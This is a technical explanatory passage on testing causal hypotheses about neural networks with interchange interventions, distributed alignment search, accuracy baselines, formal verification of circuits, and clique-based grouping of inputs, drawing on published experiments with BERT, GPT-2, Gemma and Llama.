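Researchers have to find an explanation before they can check it, and the search also takes computation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits, subsets of a network's neurons that explain some behaviour. One of their problems is to find a circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the whole network when it runs on its own. They considered multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers and also form part of transformers.

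Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small circuit that matches a network on a single given input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but no known algorithm can always find one in a reasonable time as the network grows. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, because it requires ruling out a counterexample among all possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a dataset and then fail on other inputs.

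Finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the network is shallow, and so is finding one that is only close to the smallest possible size. But for a given input, an efficient algorithm can find a circuit that reproduces the output and identify one neuron that is essential to it, although many of the circuit's other neurons may be unnecessary.

These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network could be much easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but say the evidence so far is against it. The results also concern the search for a circuit, whereas a swap experiment can start from a high-level model and an alignment that someone has already proposed. But related tasks are similarly hard. Finding the largest set of inputs among which every swap passes is also NP-hard in general, and causal scrubbing, another way to test explanations, can take time exponential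 in the size of the explanation.

### Guarantees over a region of inputs

Researchers can also try to prove that a claim holds throughout a small region around some known inputs, which covers more than a sample but less than every possible input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in image classifiers using a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output for infinitely many inputs at once. They joined a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both received the same input, then used the verifier to try to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in a small region around a known image. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, leaving it out only if the proof still succeeds.

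They compared this with the same algorithm checking only sampled inputs. The table gives the share of the sampling version's circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, and the average time per circuit for both versions.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Time with sampling | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
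| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the circuits from the proof version held throughout, and they were only slightly larger. On MNIST, for instance, they averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the sampling version. So the sampling version usually missed a small change to the image that would have broken its circuit.

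A second guarantee from Hadad and colleagues is closer to a swap. The base image stays fixed, while everything outside the circuit takes the values it has on a source image. The verifier proves that the circuit's output stays close to the network's original output for every source image in a region. This covers infinitely many swaps, and finding one circuit took between 3 and 90 minutes on average, depending on the dataset. But these swaps only change parts that are irrelevant under the explanation, so the expected output is always roughly the same. Testing whether a part of the network holds x + y would also require swaps that change the output in a specific way. The method only works on networks that verifiers can handle, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

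In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) handled larger networks by proving a narrower property. One of their certificates guarantees that an attention head gives the most weight to the same token throughout a small region around a prompt. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, they certified this in 70.2% of cases in the first layer and 47.9% in the second. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of the GPT-2 medium cases, so many of the uncertified cases may be stable too.

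Zhang and colleagues vary the vectors that represent the tokens within very small regions. The typical radius is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest prompt with one token replaced, so the region around a prompt contains no other prompt. On BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, they also tried regions that span five paraphrases of a sentence. Depending on the set of paraphrases, one first-layer head kept the same top token in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%. The certificates beyond the first layer still depend partly on sampling, because they use an error estimate from samples, enlarged by a safety factor.

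In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee about changes to the dataset instead. They run a circuit-finding algorithm on many random subsets of the data, keep the components it selects consistently, and leave undecided those it selects only some of the time. With a stated level of confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to r examples would not change the decisions about the other components. If each example has a 90% chance of being left out of a subset, and a decision requires more than 95% agreement, their formula gives r = 5. They applied the method to image classifiers and to GPT-2 small.

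This deals with the worry that a circuit depends on a few accidental examples, but it can make rare exceptions harder to find. The certified decisions would stay the same even if the five added examples were inputs on which the network behaves differently.

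## Running the check step by step

In a data-restricted check, all base and source inputs come from a dataset or from the distribution behind it. Running one takes a series of choices, and most of them can change the score. In order, a researcher has to:

1. choose a task and a set of inputs
2. decide what to do with inputs that the network gets wrong
3. write down the high-level model
4. choose locations in the network where its variables might be
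5. find an alignment at those locations
6. draw base and source inputs
7. run matching swaps in the two models
8. score the swaps on inputs that played no part in finding the alignment.

### The inputs and the hypothesis

Researchers tend to pick tasks for which a computer can generate both the questions and the answers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses tasks such as two-digit addition, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and questions about a city's country, continent or language. It includes six wordings of each addition problem so that a result doesn't depend on one wording.

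Most networks get some of the inputs wrong. Mueller and colleagues drop every pair in which the network answers either input incorrectly, and Geiger and colleagues also kept only correctly answered examples in 2021. The high-level model always gives the right answer, so it would disagree with the network on the dropped inputs even before any swap. But dropping them narrows the claim. Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, answers 65% of the benchmark's addition problems correctly. If its mistakes on the two inputs are independent, only about 42% of random pairs remain.

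Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, found a way to include the network's wrong answers in the check. The researcher lists the possible answers, such as the four labels of a multiple-choice question, and gives a rule for how a swap should change the answer. The method then sets the target for each swap using the network's own probabilities for those answers, whether or not the network is right. On science questions, an alignment learned this way tracked the network's answers, including the wrong ones, better than an alignment trained on the correct answers.

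The high-level model has to predict an output for every swap. For addition, Mueller and colleagues use the method taught in schools as the high-level model. Its intermediate variable, the carry, is 1 if the ones digits add up to at least 10 and 0 otherwise, and the model adds it to the tens digits. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, swapping in the source's carry changes it from 1 to 0, so the model outputs 32 instead of 42.

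A high-level model can leave some steps unexplained. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the network first works out the position of the right option and then looks up the label at that position. The high-level model gets the position from a table of inputs and answers, so passing the check would not show how the network finds that position.

Muratore and Mathis point out that the score depends only on the high-level model's outputs, not its internal steps. Two models that predict the same output after every tested swap therefore get the same score. This is a good reason to write down rival models at this stage, before choosing the inputs needed to tell them apart.

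### Where to look

Testing every location usually takes too much computation, so researchers narrow the search by hand. When Geiger and colleagues searched BERT for the relation between two phrases in 2021, they considered only the positions of those phrases' words and of two special tokens that BERT adds to its input. For addition, Mueller and colleagues try every layer, but only at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number.

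A location's position in the text can vary between prompts. For example, the correct label in a multiple-choice question appears later if the question is longer, so Mueller and colleagues allow alignments that define the position by its role in each prompt. If every location tested fails, the variable may still be somewhere that nobody tried, or in a form that the chosen method can't find.

### Distributed alignment search

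The researcher must also decide which part of the activations at a location to swap. The variable may not have any neurons to itself, as in the AND network, whose weights rotate its two inputs by 20 degrees. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a rotation that gives the variable its own coordinates. Each swap then has three parts:

1. Rotate the layer's activations on the base and on the source into the new coordinates.
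2. Replace some of the base's coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network continue from there.

The same operation fits in one line. If the columns of the matrix W are the directions that belong to the variable, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another, then

new activations = base + W Wᵀ (source − base).

Multiplying by Wᵀ gives the difference between the source and the base along those directions, and multiplying by W converts that difference back into activations. The component perpendicular to those directions keeps its value from the base.

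In the AND network, the first input lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34). The base (0, 1) gives the activations (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). They differ by exactly one step along that direction, so the swap produces the source's activations, (0.60, 1.28). These sum to 1.88, above the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "true" as predicted. When the swap replaced only the first neuron, the sum was 1.54, which is below the threshold.

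DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in whatever direction reduces an error. It can't use the share of passing swaps as its error, because a tiny change to the rotation usually leaves that share exactly the same. Instead it uses the probability that the network gives to the predicted output. For each training example, the high-level model computes the output that should follow the swap, the network runs with the rotated swap, and the error is

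−log(probability of the predicted output).

The error is 0 if the network gives the predicted output a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training changes only the rotation, not the network's weights or the high-level model. The software keeps the matrix a true rotation, so it can't stretch the activations. If the high-level model has several variables, each gets a separate set of coordinates, and any coordinates left over keep their values from the base.

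More than one rotation can get a perfect score. In the AND network, a rotation that is off by up to about 3 degrees in one direction or 6 in the other still passes every swap, because the output only has to be on the right side of the threshold.

Gradient descent also leaves some choices to the researcher, including where to swap and how many dimensions to swap. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over the number of dimensions. Muratore and Mathis list variants that automate more of the work. One learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation, and another trains a second network to search across token positions. A third trains on several tasks at once, so that swapping along the directions for one attribute doesn't change the others. Other researchers replace the rotation with a non-linear map, which makes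 it much easier to fit a wrong hypothesis.

### Choosing pairs that separate the hypotheses

Pairing inputs at random is simple, but many random pairs can't distinguish one hypothesis from another. Muratore and Mathis describe a question about the colour of coconuts whose four options have the labels X, C, P and A. The right answer, brown, is second, so its label is C. Suppose the source is another question, with the labels K, B, Q and D, whose right answer is fourth. The possible results of a swap are then easy to tell apart:

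- If the swapped part holds the position of the answer, the network should answer A, the fourth label in the base.
- If it holds the label itself, the network should answer D.
- If it has no effect, the network will still answer C.

If the two questions had the same labels in the same order, the first two predictions would be identical, so Mueller and colleagues include pairs that differ in both the position of the answer and the labels.

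For addition, half of the input pairs are random, and the other half always differ in whether they carry, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Only about half of the random pairs differ in this way. The second kind of pair also keeps some digits the same, which makes a swap less likely to have unintended effects.

Running the swaps is then mechanical. For a language model, a swap usually passes if the highest-scoring token after the swap is the one the high-level model predicts.

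### Interchange intervention accuracy and its baseline

A location that has no effect on the network's output can still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) well above zero, because some swaps should leave the output unchanged.

In the three-digit adder, a swap on S1 should change the output from x + y + z to x′ + y′ + z. If x′ + y′ happens to equal x + y, the output should stay the same. There is one way to get a sum of 0 from two digits, two ways to get 1, and so on up to ten ways to get 9, after which the numbers fall back to one way to get 18. The number of ways to choose x, y, x′ and y′ so that the sums match is therefore

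1² + 2² + … + 9² + 10² + 9² + … + 2² + 1² = 670.

That is 6.7% of the 10,000 possible choices, so the idle neuron H3 has an IIA of 6.7% as a candidate for S1.

The baseline is much higher when there are only two possible outputs. In the hierarchical equality task that Geiger and colleagues used in 2023, the input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if both the first pair and the last pair are equal, or if neither is. The left relation records whether the first two objects are equal. If each pair is equal half the time, the base and source have the same left relation half the time. In those cases, swapping it requires no change in the output, so an inert location scores 50%.

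If we count only swaps that should change the output, an inert location scores 0% on any task and no longer gets this free credit. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues called the input pairs for such swaps *impactful* and used only those pairs when they compared swap success rates with probe accuracy.

Leaving out the swaps that require no change doesn't remove every baseline. If S1 is paired with the neuron in the second adder that holds the complete sum, a swap gives x′ + y′ + z′, which is right whenever z′ = z. This wrong alignment scores 10% with or without those swaps.

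The swaps that require no change are also informative in their own right. The table gives the scores that four kinds of location would get as candidates for the left relation in hierarchical equality:

| What the location does | All swaps | Output should change | Output should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the left relation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Has no effect | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Holds the final answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
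| Flips the answer after any swap | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The overall score doesn't distinguish between the three wrong candidates. If only swaps that should change the output are counted, the inert location scores poorly, but the location that always flips the answer gets a perfect score. It is therefore best to report separate scores for swaps that should change the output and swaps that shouldn't. The problem is less severe when there are many possible outputs, because disrupting the network is then unlikely to produce the predicted output by chance.

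Half of the base prompts in Mueller and colleagues' questions about cities ask about the attribute that the swap targets, and half ask about another attribute. A swap that targets the continent should change the answer to a question about the continent but not to one about the language. Replacing the entire vector of activations does poorly on this test because it changes the other attributes too.

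### Swapping several variables at once

A high-level model can pass every swap of a single variable and still be wrong, as the adder with a spare copy of its input showed. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner et al., 2023) gives another example, a network that takes a majority vote among five identical units. Each unit is 1 if the network's input is a number between 5 and 10, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if most of the units are 1.

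The high-level model describes the five units as if they computed different things. Two check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both. The model outputs 1 if at least four of the five are 1. This description of the network is false, but the model and the network always give the same output when there are no swaps.

The two models also agree after every swap of a single variable. If the base is between 5 and 10, all five of the network's units and all five high-level variables are 1. A swap leaves at least four at 1 in each model, which is enough for either rule. If the base is outside that range, all five of the network's units are 0, and a swap can turn on only one. At least three of the high-level variables are 0, so at most three are 1 after a swap. Both models therefore output 0. Since the models agree in both cases, the IIA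 is 100%.

Swapping two variables at once reveals the mistake. With 7 as the base and 1 as the source, we can swap the two variables that supposedly check whether the number is at least 5. Both become 0 in both models, which leaves three units that are 1. Three is still a majority, so the network outputs 1, but the high-level model needs four and outputs 0.

Counting only swaps that should change the output would also have given a warning, because no single swap in this example should change it, leaving nothing to score. The adder with the spare copy would give no such warning, because many single swaps change its output exactly as predicted and only joint swaps can reveal the problem.

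With five variables, there are 31 ways to choose which ones to swap, before choosing sources. Jenner and colleagues think a fairly small random sample of these combinations is plausibly enough, but they aren't sure how much it misses. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) takes the value of each intermediate variable from a separate source and replaces them all in the same run. Single swaps are still worth including because they can catch errors that most joint swaps miss. If an adder went wrong only when exactly one of its hidden neurons conflicted with the spare copy, most joint swaps would pass and the single swaps would fail.

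### Scoring on inputs the search never used

Because DAS trains the rotation to make swaps pass, its score on the training swaps can be too high. This problem is more serious when the rotation has more free parameters. In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for a 256-dimensional subspace in a 768-dimensional layer of BERT. Specifying such a subspace takes 256 × 512 = 131,072 numbers, and they trained on 10,000 examples. A search with that many free parameters might fit chance patterns in the training examples in addition to the variable itself.

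Choosing the best-scoring layer, position or number of dimensions also requires fresh swaps for the final test. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) therefore uses three separate sets of pairs: one to search for the alignment, one to choose its settings and one for the final test.

It is safer to divide the inputs into training and test sets before forming pairs, because an alignment that had picked up a quirk of one training input could still benefit from it if that input appeared in a test pair with a different partner. Mueller and colleagues go further for one task, which involves sentences about people, and use names in the private test set that appear in none of the public data. Even then, a perfect score on a small test set doesn't rule out failures. Their private test set for the colour questions has only 50 questions, so if every swap passed, the true failure rate could still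 be about 6%.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first demonstrated DAS on hierarchical equality. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples in which each object was a random vector. The network reached 100% accuracy, including on vectors absent from its training data.

They then tested three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first computes both equality relations and compares them. The second computes only the left relation and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores only the identity of the first object. They compared DAS with a brute-force search that tried groups of neighbouring neurons, and with the assignment of whole neurons that was closest to the rotation DAS had learned. The IIA in the first hidden layer was:

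| Method | Both relations | Left relation only | Identity of first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 neurons, 1 dimension per variable | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| DAS, 16 neurons, 8 dimensions per variable | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| DAS, 32 neurons, 16 dimensions per variable | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Brute-force search over neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Closest assignment of whole neurons | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

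The brute-force search found very little, since an inert location would score about 0.50. A researcher who considered only whole neurons would have rejected a hypothesis that fit almost perfectly under DAS. The high scores for the left relation alone are expected, because a network that computes both relations also computes the left one.

With 16 neurons and 8 dimensions per variable, the score for both relations fell to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third. The network has probably started to combine the two relations by then, so they can no longer be swapped separately.

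These results are the best of three training runs, scored on the training swaps. Overfitting is still unlikely, because an 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-neuron layer takes only 64 numbers to specify, and Geiger and colleagues trained on 640,000 examples.

DAS took about 500 seconds. The brute-force search took 31 seconds, but it tried only 32 groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every set of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years.

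They also trained a second rotation inside the first to examine what the aligned subspaces contained. The subspace for the left relation seemed to hold only the relation, because a search inside it for the identity of the first object scored 0.51. The result was different for BERT on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a perfect alignment for the relation between the two words that differ, such as "dog" and "mammal", but a search inside that subspace for the identity of one of the words scored 0.97 to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words side by side, so swapping both of them had the same effect as swapping the relation. Even an IIA of 100% for a variable therefore doesn't show that the network has computed that variable by the layer in question, because the network may only have gathered the information needed to compute it.

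As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which answer at chance. DAS couldn't raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer contains so many directions that some happen to change the output in the right way. A high IIA is therefore stronger evidence if the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size.

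### How alignment methods compare in 2025 and 2026

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four other methods on larger language models. The simplest swaps the full vector of activations at a location. The other three learn a mask that selects what to swap. One selects among individual neurons, and another among principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The last selects among the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once.

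The table gives the IIA as a percentage for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Position of answer | Label of answer | Carry | Continent of city | Country of city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
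| Mask over autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |

DAS has the highest average in every column. Mueller and colleagues didn't find this surprising, because DAS is the only method that builds its directions specifically for the variable. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons, even though people train these autoencoders to find meaningful features.

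Even the best method can provide weak evidence for a hypothesis. On the questions about cities, half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a location with no effect on the output would score about 50%. An average of 58% for the country is only slightly better. The label of the answer is easy to find, and even swapping the full vector scores 100% in at least one layer. This is because the activations at the last token contain the answer late in the network, so copying all of them copies the answer.

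For the carry, a location with no effect on the output would score about 25%, because it is right only on pairs that require no change, which are half of the random pairs and none of the others. On Gemma-2, all five methods averaged between 29% and 33%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. They suggest that these networks may not have a carry variable, or may represent it in a form that linear methods can't isolate.

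A follow-up competition tested the second possibility. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that one team submitted two versions of DAS with non-linear steps. On Llama, the simpler version raised the average for the continent from 75% to 84% and for the country from 58% to 70%. It made almost no difference to the carry, at 53% compared with 54%. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and call for more controls.

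Newer methods make the search easier but not much more accurate. Chang and colleagues record how the output changes after swaps on each high-level variable and at each candidate location. They then match variables to locations with similar effects using optimal transport, which pairs up two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. On the colour questions with Gemma-2 2B, this came within 3.5 percentage points of a full DAS search without learning any rotation. When they used the matching only to decide where to run DAS, accuracy was close to that of the full search and the process was about 20 times faster. Muratore and Mathis matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised alignment on the same benchmark without using any correct answers.

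Rankings also depend on what a benchmark measures. CausalGym, an earlier benchmark, scores methods by the size of their effect on the output, whereas the comparisons above count correct predictions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that DAS typically scored two to three times as high on CausalGym as swapping a layer's entire state. DAS can outscore the full swap, even though the entire state includes everything DAS could have swapped, because it trains its directions to have a large effect and can find ones that push the output further than the source's full state would. On CausalGym's measure of selectivity, DAS typically beat the full swap at only two of the nine model sizes.

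## Finding the inputs on which the hypothesis holds

A score near 100% supports a hypothesis and a score near the baseline counts against it, but many experiments fall in between. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask how to interpret an IIA of 70%. IIA is an average, so the high-level model might describe the network exactly on most inputs and fail on the rest, or it might be misleading about all of them. To tell these cases apart, researchers can look at which pairs of inputs fail and search for a set of inputs on which every swap passes.

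### A graph of inputs

Researchers first run swaps between every pair of inputs in a sample. They then draw a graph in which each input is a node. An edge joins two inputs if the swaps between them pass in both directions, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source. A clique is a set of inputs in which every pair has an edge. If we treat a clique as the whole dataset, the hypothesis passes every swap.

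The two hand-built adders show what these graphs can look like. Each has 1,000 possible inputs. When S1 is paired with H1 in the first adder, which is correct, all 1,000 inputs form a single clique. Two wrong alignments also produce cliques:

- If S1 is paired with the idle neuron H3 in the first adder, a swap passes only when the base and source have the same x + y. The inputs split into 19 cliques, one for each possible sum. The largest contains the 100 inputs with x + y = 9.
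- If S1 is paired with the neuron in the second adder that holds the complete sum, a swap passes only when the base and source have the same z. The inputs split into ten cliques of 100.

So a wrong hypothesis can score perfectly on 100 inputs for different reasons. In the first case, S1 never varies within a clique, so no swap should change the output. In the second case, most swaps change the output exactly as predicted, but z never varies.

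An edge requires both directions to pass, so the share of pairs with an edge can't exceed the IIA on those pairs. If each direction passed 90% of the time, independently of the other, 81% of pairs would have an edge.

### Cliques and near-cliques

Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so researchers use a fast search that finds large ones, though not necessarily the largest. Because every pair in a clique must pass, its size is also very sensitive to stray failures. If 1% of the pairs among 1,000 inputs fail at random, the largest clique almost certainly contains fewer than 370 inputs, even though the IIA is at least 99%. There are about 10^285 ways to choose 370 inputs, but the chance that all 68,265 pairs in a given choice pass is about 10^−298.

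Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, search for near-cliques instead, in which at least 98% of pairs have an edge. Their search is greedy, which means that it makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back:

1. Rank the inputs by their number of edges and take the top ten as starting points.
2. From each starting point, keep adding the input that leaves the highest share of pairs joined, and stop when every possible addition would bring that share below 98%.
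3. Keep the largest of the ten sets, remove its inputs from the graph, and search again among the rest.

The researcher sets the maximum number of groups, and the inputs left at the end form the last group. A greedy search can miss a larger group, so the size it finds is only a lower limit on the size of the largest group.

The 98% threshold also lets in some inputs that don't belong. A perfect clique of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs. Adding an input that fails with all 100 leaves 4,950 edges among 5,050 pairs, still just over 98%.

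### Language inference in BERT

The method goes back to the 2020 study in which Geiger, Richardson and Potts ran seven million swaps on BERT. Among the 2,678 examples in their dataset, a greedy search found four subsets, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, in which every swap passed. They calculated that if swaps affected the output at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would be below 10^−8.

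An inert location, where swaps never change the output, is a harder baseline to beat. It would pass every swap between examples with the same word relation. Exactly half of the dataset has each relation, so if the network answered every example correctly, an inert location would have two cliques of 1,339 examples, far larger than any the search found in BERT. The four subsets are still evidence, because many of the swaps within them changed the output. The largest subset contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (the more specific word in each pair, such as "flowers" beside "plants"). Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign that the subset covers a coherent area of meaning.

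In 2021 they applied a more systematic version of the method to sentence pairs that combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". Each of their 13 main high-level models had one intermediate variable, the relation between two matching words or phrases. For each model and each candidate location, they took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They recorded the largest clique that contained at least one pair whose swap changed the output.

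They compared BERT with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. BERT answered 88% of the test examples correctly, and the LSTM answered 46%. Depending on the high-level model, BERT's largest clique contained 5.5% to 38.3% of the examples, and the LSTM's contained 0.4% to 2.5%, or 4 to 25 examples. Cliques as small as the LSTM's can arise by chance. In a random graph with 1,000 nodes and half of all possible edges, the largest clique has about 15 nodes.

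BERT's best result was for the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "odd idea" and "idea". At one position in the fourth layer, Geiger and colleagues found a clique of 383 examples. The hypothesis doesn't necessarily fail on the other 617 examples, because a few scattered failures are enough to keep a clique small.

They also tried alternative models whose variable depended on different words. None had a larger clique, but some came close. The clique had 372 examples when the variable also depended on the subject noun of the first sentence, and 356 when it also depended on that sentence's verb. A difference of 11 examples in a single sample of 1,000 is weak evidence for one model over another.

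The requirement for an output-changing swap is also weak, because only one of the 73,153 pairs in a clique of 383 has to change the output. Geiger and colleagues argue that this guarantees that the network uses the variable. One such pair does rule out a completely inert location, but an inert location might pass on all the other 73,152.

### A missing variable in a logic task

Li and colleagues use the groups to improve the hypothesis. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to judge whether a logical formula is true of six symbols, t0 to t5. The formula can be written with five variables:

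- o1 is true if t2 and t4 differ
- o2 is true if t0 and t5 differ
- o3 is true if t1 and t3 match
- o4 = o1 AND o2
- o5 = o4 OR o3, which is the answer.

In the data, o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time. The network reached 99.7% accuracy.

The first high-level model was deliberately incomplete and contained only o5. DAS aligned o5 almost perfectly with a location at the final token, as expected, since the network has to produce the answer there. It also found an earlier location with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph for this earlier location split into two groups, one in which o4 was always false and one in which it was always true.

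This is the pattern we would expect if the earlier location held only o3. After a swap, the network would then output

(o4 from the base) OR (o3 from the source),

whereas the high-level model copies the source's answer, which is

(o4 from the source) OR (o3 from the source).

The two agree whenever the source's o3 is true, which is half the time. Otherwise they agree only if the base and source have the same o4. Since o4 is true for a quarter of inputs, two random inputs have the same o4 with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 5/8. The expected IIA is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 = 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured. A separate search for o3 also found it at this location.

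They then added o4 to the high-level model, and DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it at a later token. They repeated the process at an earlier location, where the alignment for o4 was weaker, and found a group in which o1 was always false, so they added o1 and o2. The final model matches the formula in the list above. The network could instead have computed (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), which gives the same answer on every input. That formula has no variable equal to o1 AND o2, so the nearly perfect alignment for o4 is the best evidence against it.

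The groups were useful here as clues to a better hypothesis, but they would be much weaker evidence for the original one. In the group where o4 is false, o3 and o5 are always equal, so no swap could show whether the location holds o3 or o5. In the group where o4 is true, the answer is always true, so no swap should change it.

### Entity binding in Gemma

The second experiment tested the positional hypothesis, which other researchers had already found to be partly right. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?". According to the hypothesis, the network finds the position of the statement that the question is about, then retrieves the name at that position. Li and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct by swapping the full vector of activations at the last token in layer 15.

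They ran swaps between all pairs of 512 correctly answered prompts, and only 24% of the pairs had an edge. The group on which the hypothesis held consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one. Most of the other prompts were questions about the fourth to ninth statements. If the questions are spread evenly over the ten positions, 16% of all pairs have both questions about the first three statements or the last one, so these pairs could account for most of the edges.

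Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had found the same pattern in 2025 by measuring accuracy separately for each position. That method requires a researcher to suspect that position matters. The graph search used only the results of the swaps, so it could also reveal a boundary that nobody had thought to look for.

### Combining several hypotheses

A network may also process different inputs in different ways. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and tested seven high-level models. Three had a variable for one of the numbers, three for the sum of two numbers, and one for the sum of all three.

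DAS could find each number separately in the first four layers, but this changed gradually until only the complete sum remained by layer 11. X + Y scored higher than Y + Z or X + Z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use Z when it processes Y. No partial sum fit all inputs. The complete-sum model scored 100% at every layer, but Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial because it explains none of the calculation.

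They therefore built combined models, which assign different inputs to different high-level models. For each candidate, they drew a graph whose edges have a weight of 1 if both directions pass, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A greedy algorithm then gathered the largest set of inputs it could find for each candidate while keeping the average weight above a chosen threshold. It assigned the largest of these sets to its candidate and repeated this with the remaining inputs. They assigned any inputs that no candidate could explain to the trivial model.

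The faithfulness of a hypothesis is its IIA, and its strength is the share of inputs it explains with a model other than the trivial one. Lowering the threshold makes a hypothesis stronger but less faithful.

The benefit of combining models was clearest in a second task, where GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y) on 64 possible inputs. With a threshold of 100%, single models explained at most half of the inputs, while one combination explained 75% and another explained 88%. With a threshold of 80%, every model, single or combined, explained all of them.

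Some of this improvement comes from leaving out swaps, because the algorithm scores only pairs of inputs assigned to the same model. On inputs assigned to one model, the other models' variables are null, so the combined model makes no useful prediction about swaps between inputs assigned to different models. If a combination divides its inputs equally between two models, the algorithm leaves out about half of the possible swaps.

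Dividing the inputs further makes a perfect score easier to get. For instance, if the second adder's inputs were divided by their third digit, the wrong alignment of S1 with H2 would score perfectly in all ten sets. A combined model is more convincing if a simple rule describes which inputs belong to each part and there is an independent reason to expect the network to treat them differently.

### Groups in which the variable doesn't vary

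Li and colleagues' third experiment used questions about cities from the *RAVEL* benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The questions cover 3,552 cities and six attributes of each: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The benchmark tests whether a method can change one attribute without affecting the others. Its *cause* score is the share of swaps that give the target attribute the source's value, and its *isolation* score is the share that leave answers about the other attributes unchanged. Huang and colleagues also developed a version of DAS that trains on both goals at once.

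Li and colleagues used this method to look in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city. The IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had an edge. But the search found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed. They concluded that the aligned subspace captures a few broad language clusters instead of language in general.

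The high scores don't support even that much. If the base and source are both English-speaking cities, the predicted answer after the swap is still English. So a subspace with no effect on the answer would pass every swap within the English group or within the Spanish group.

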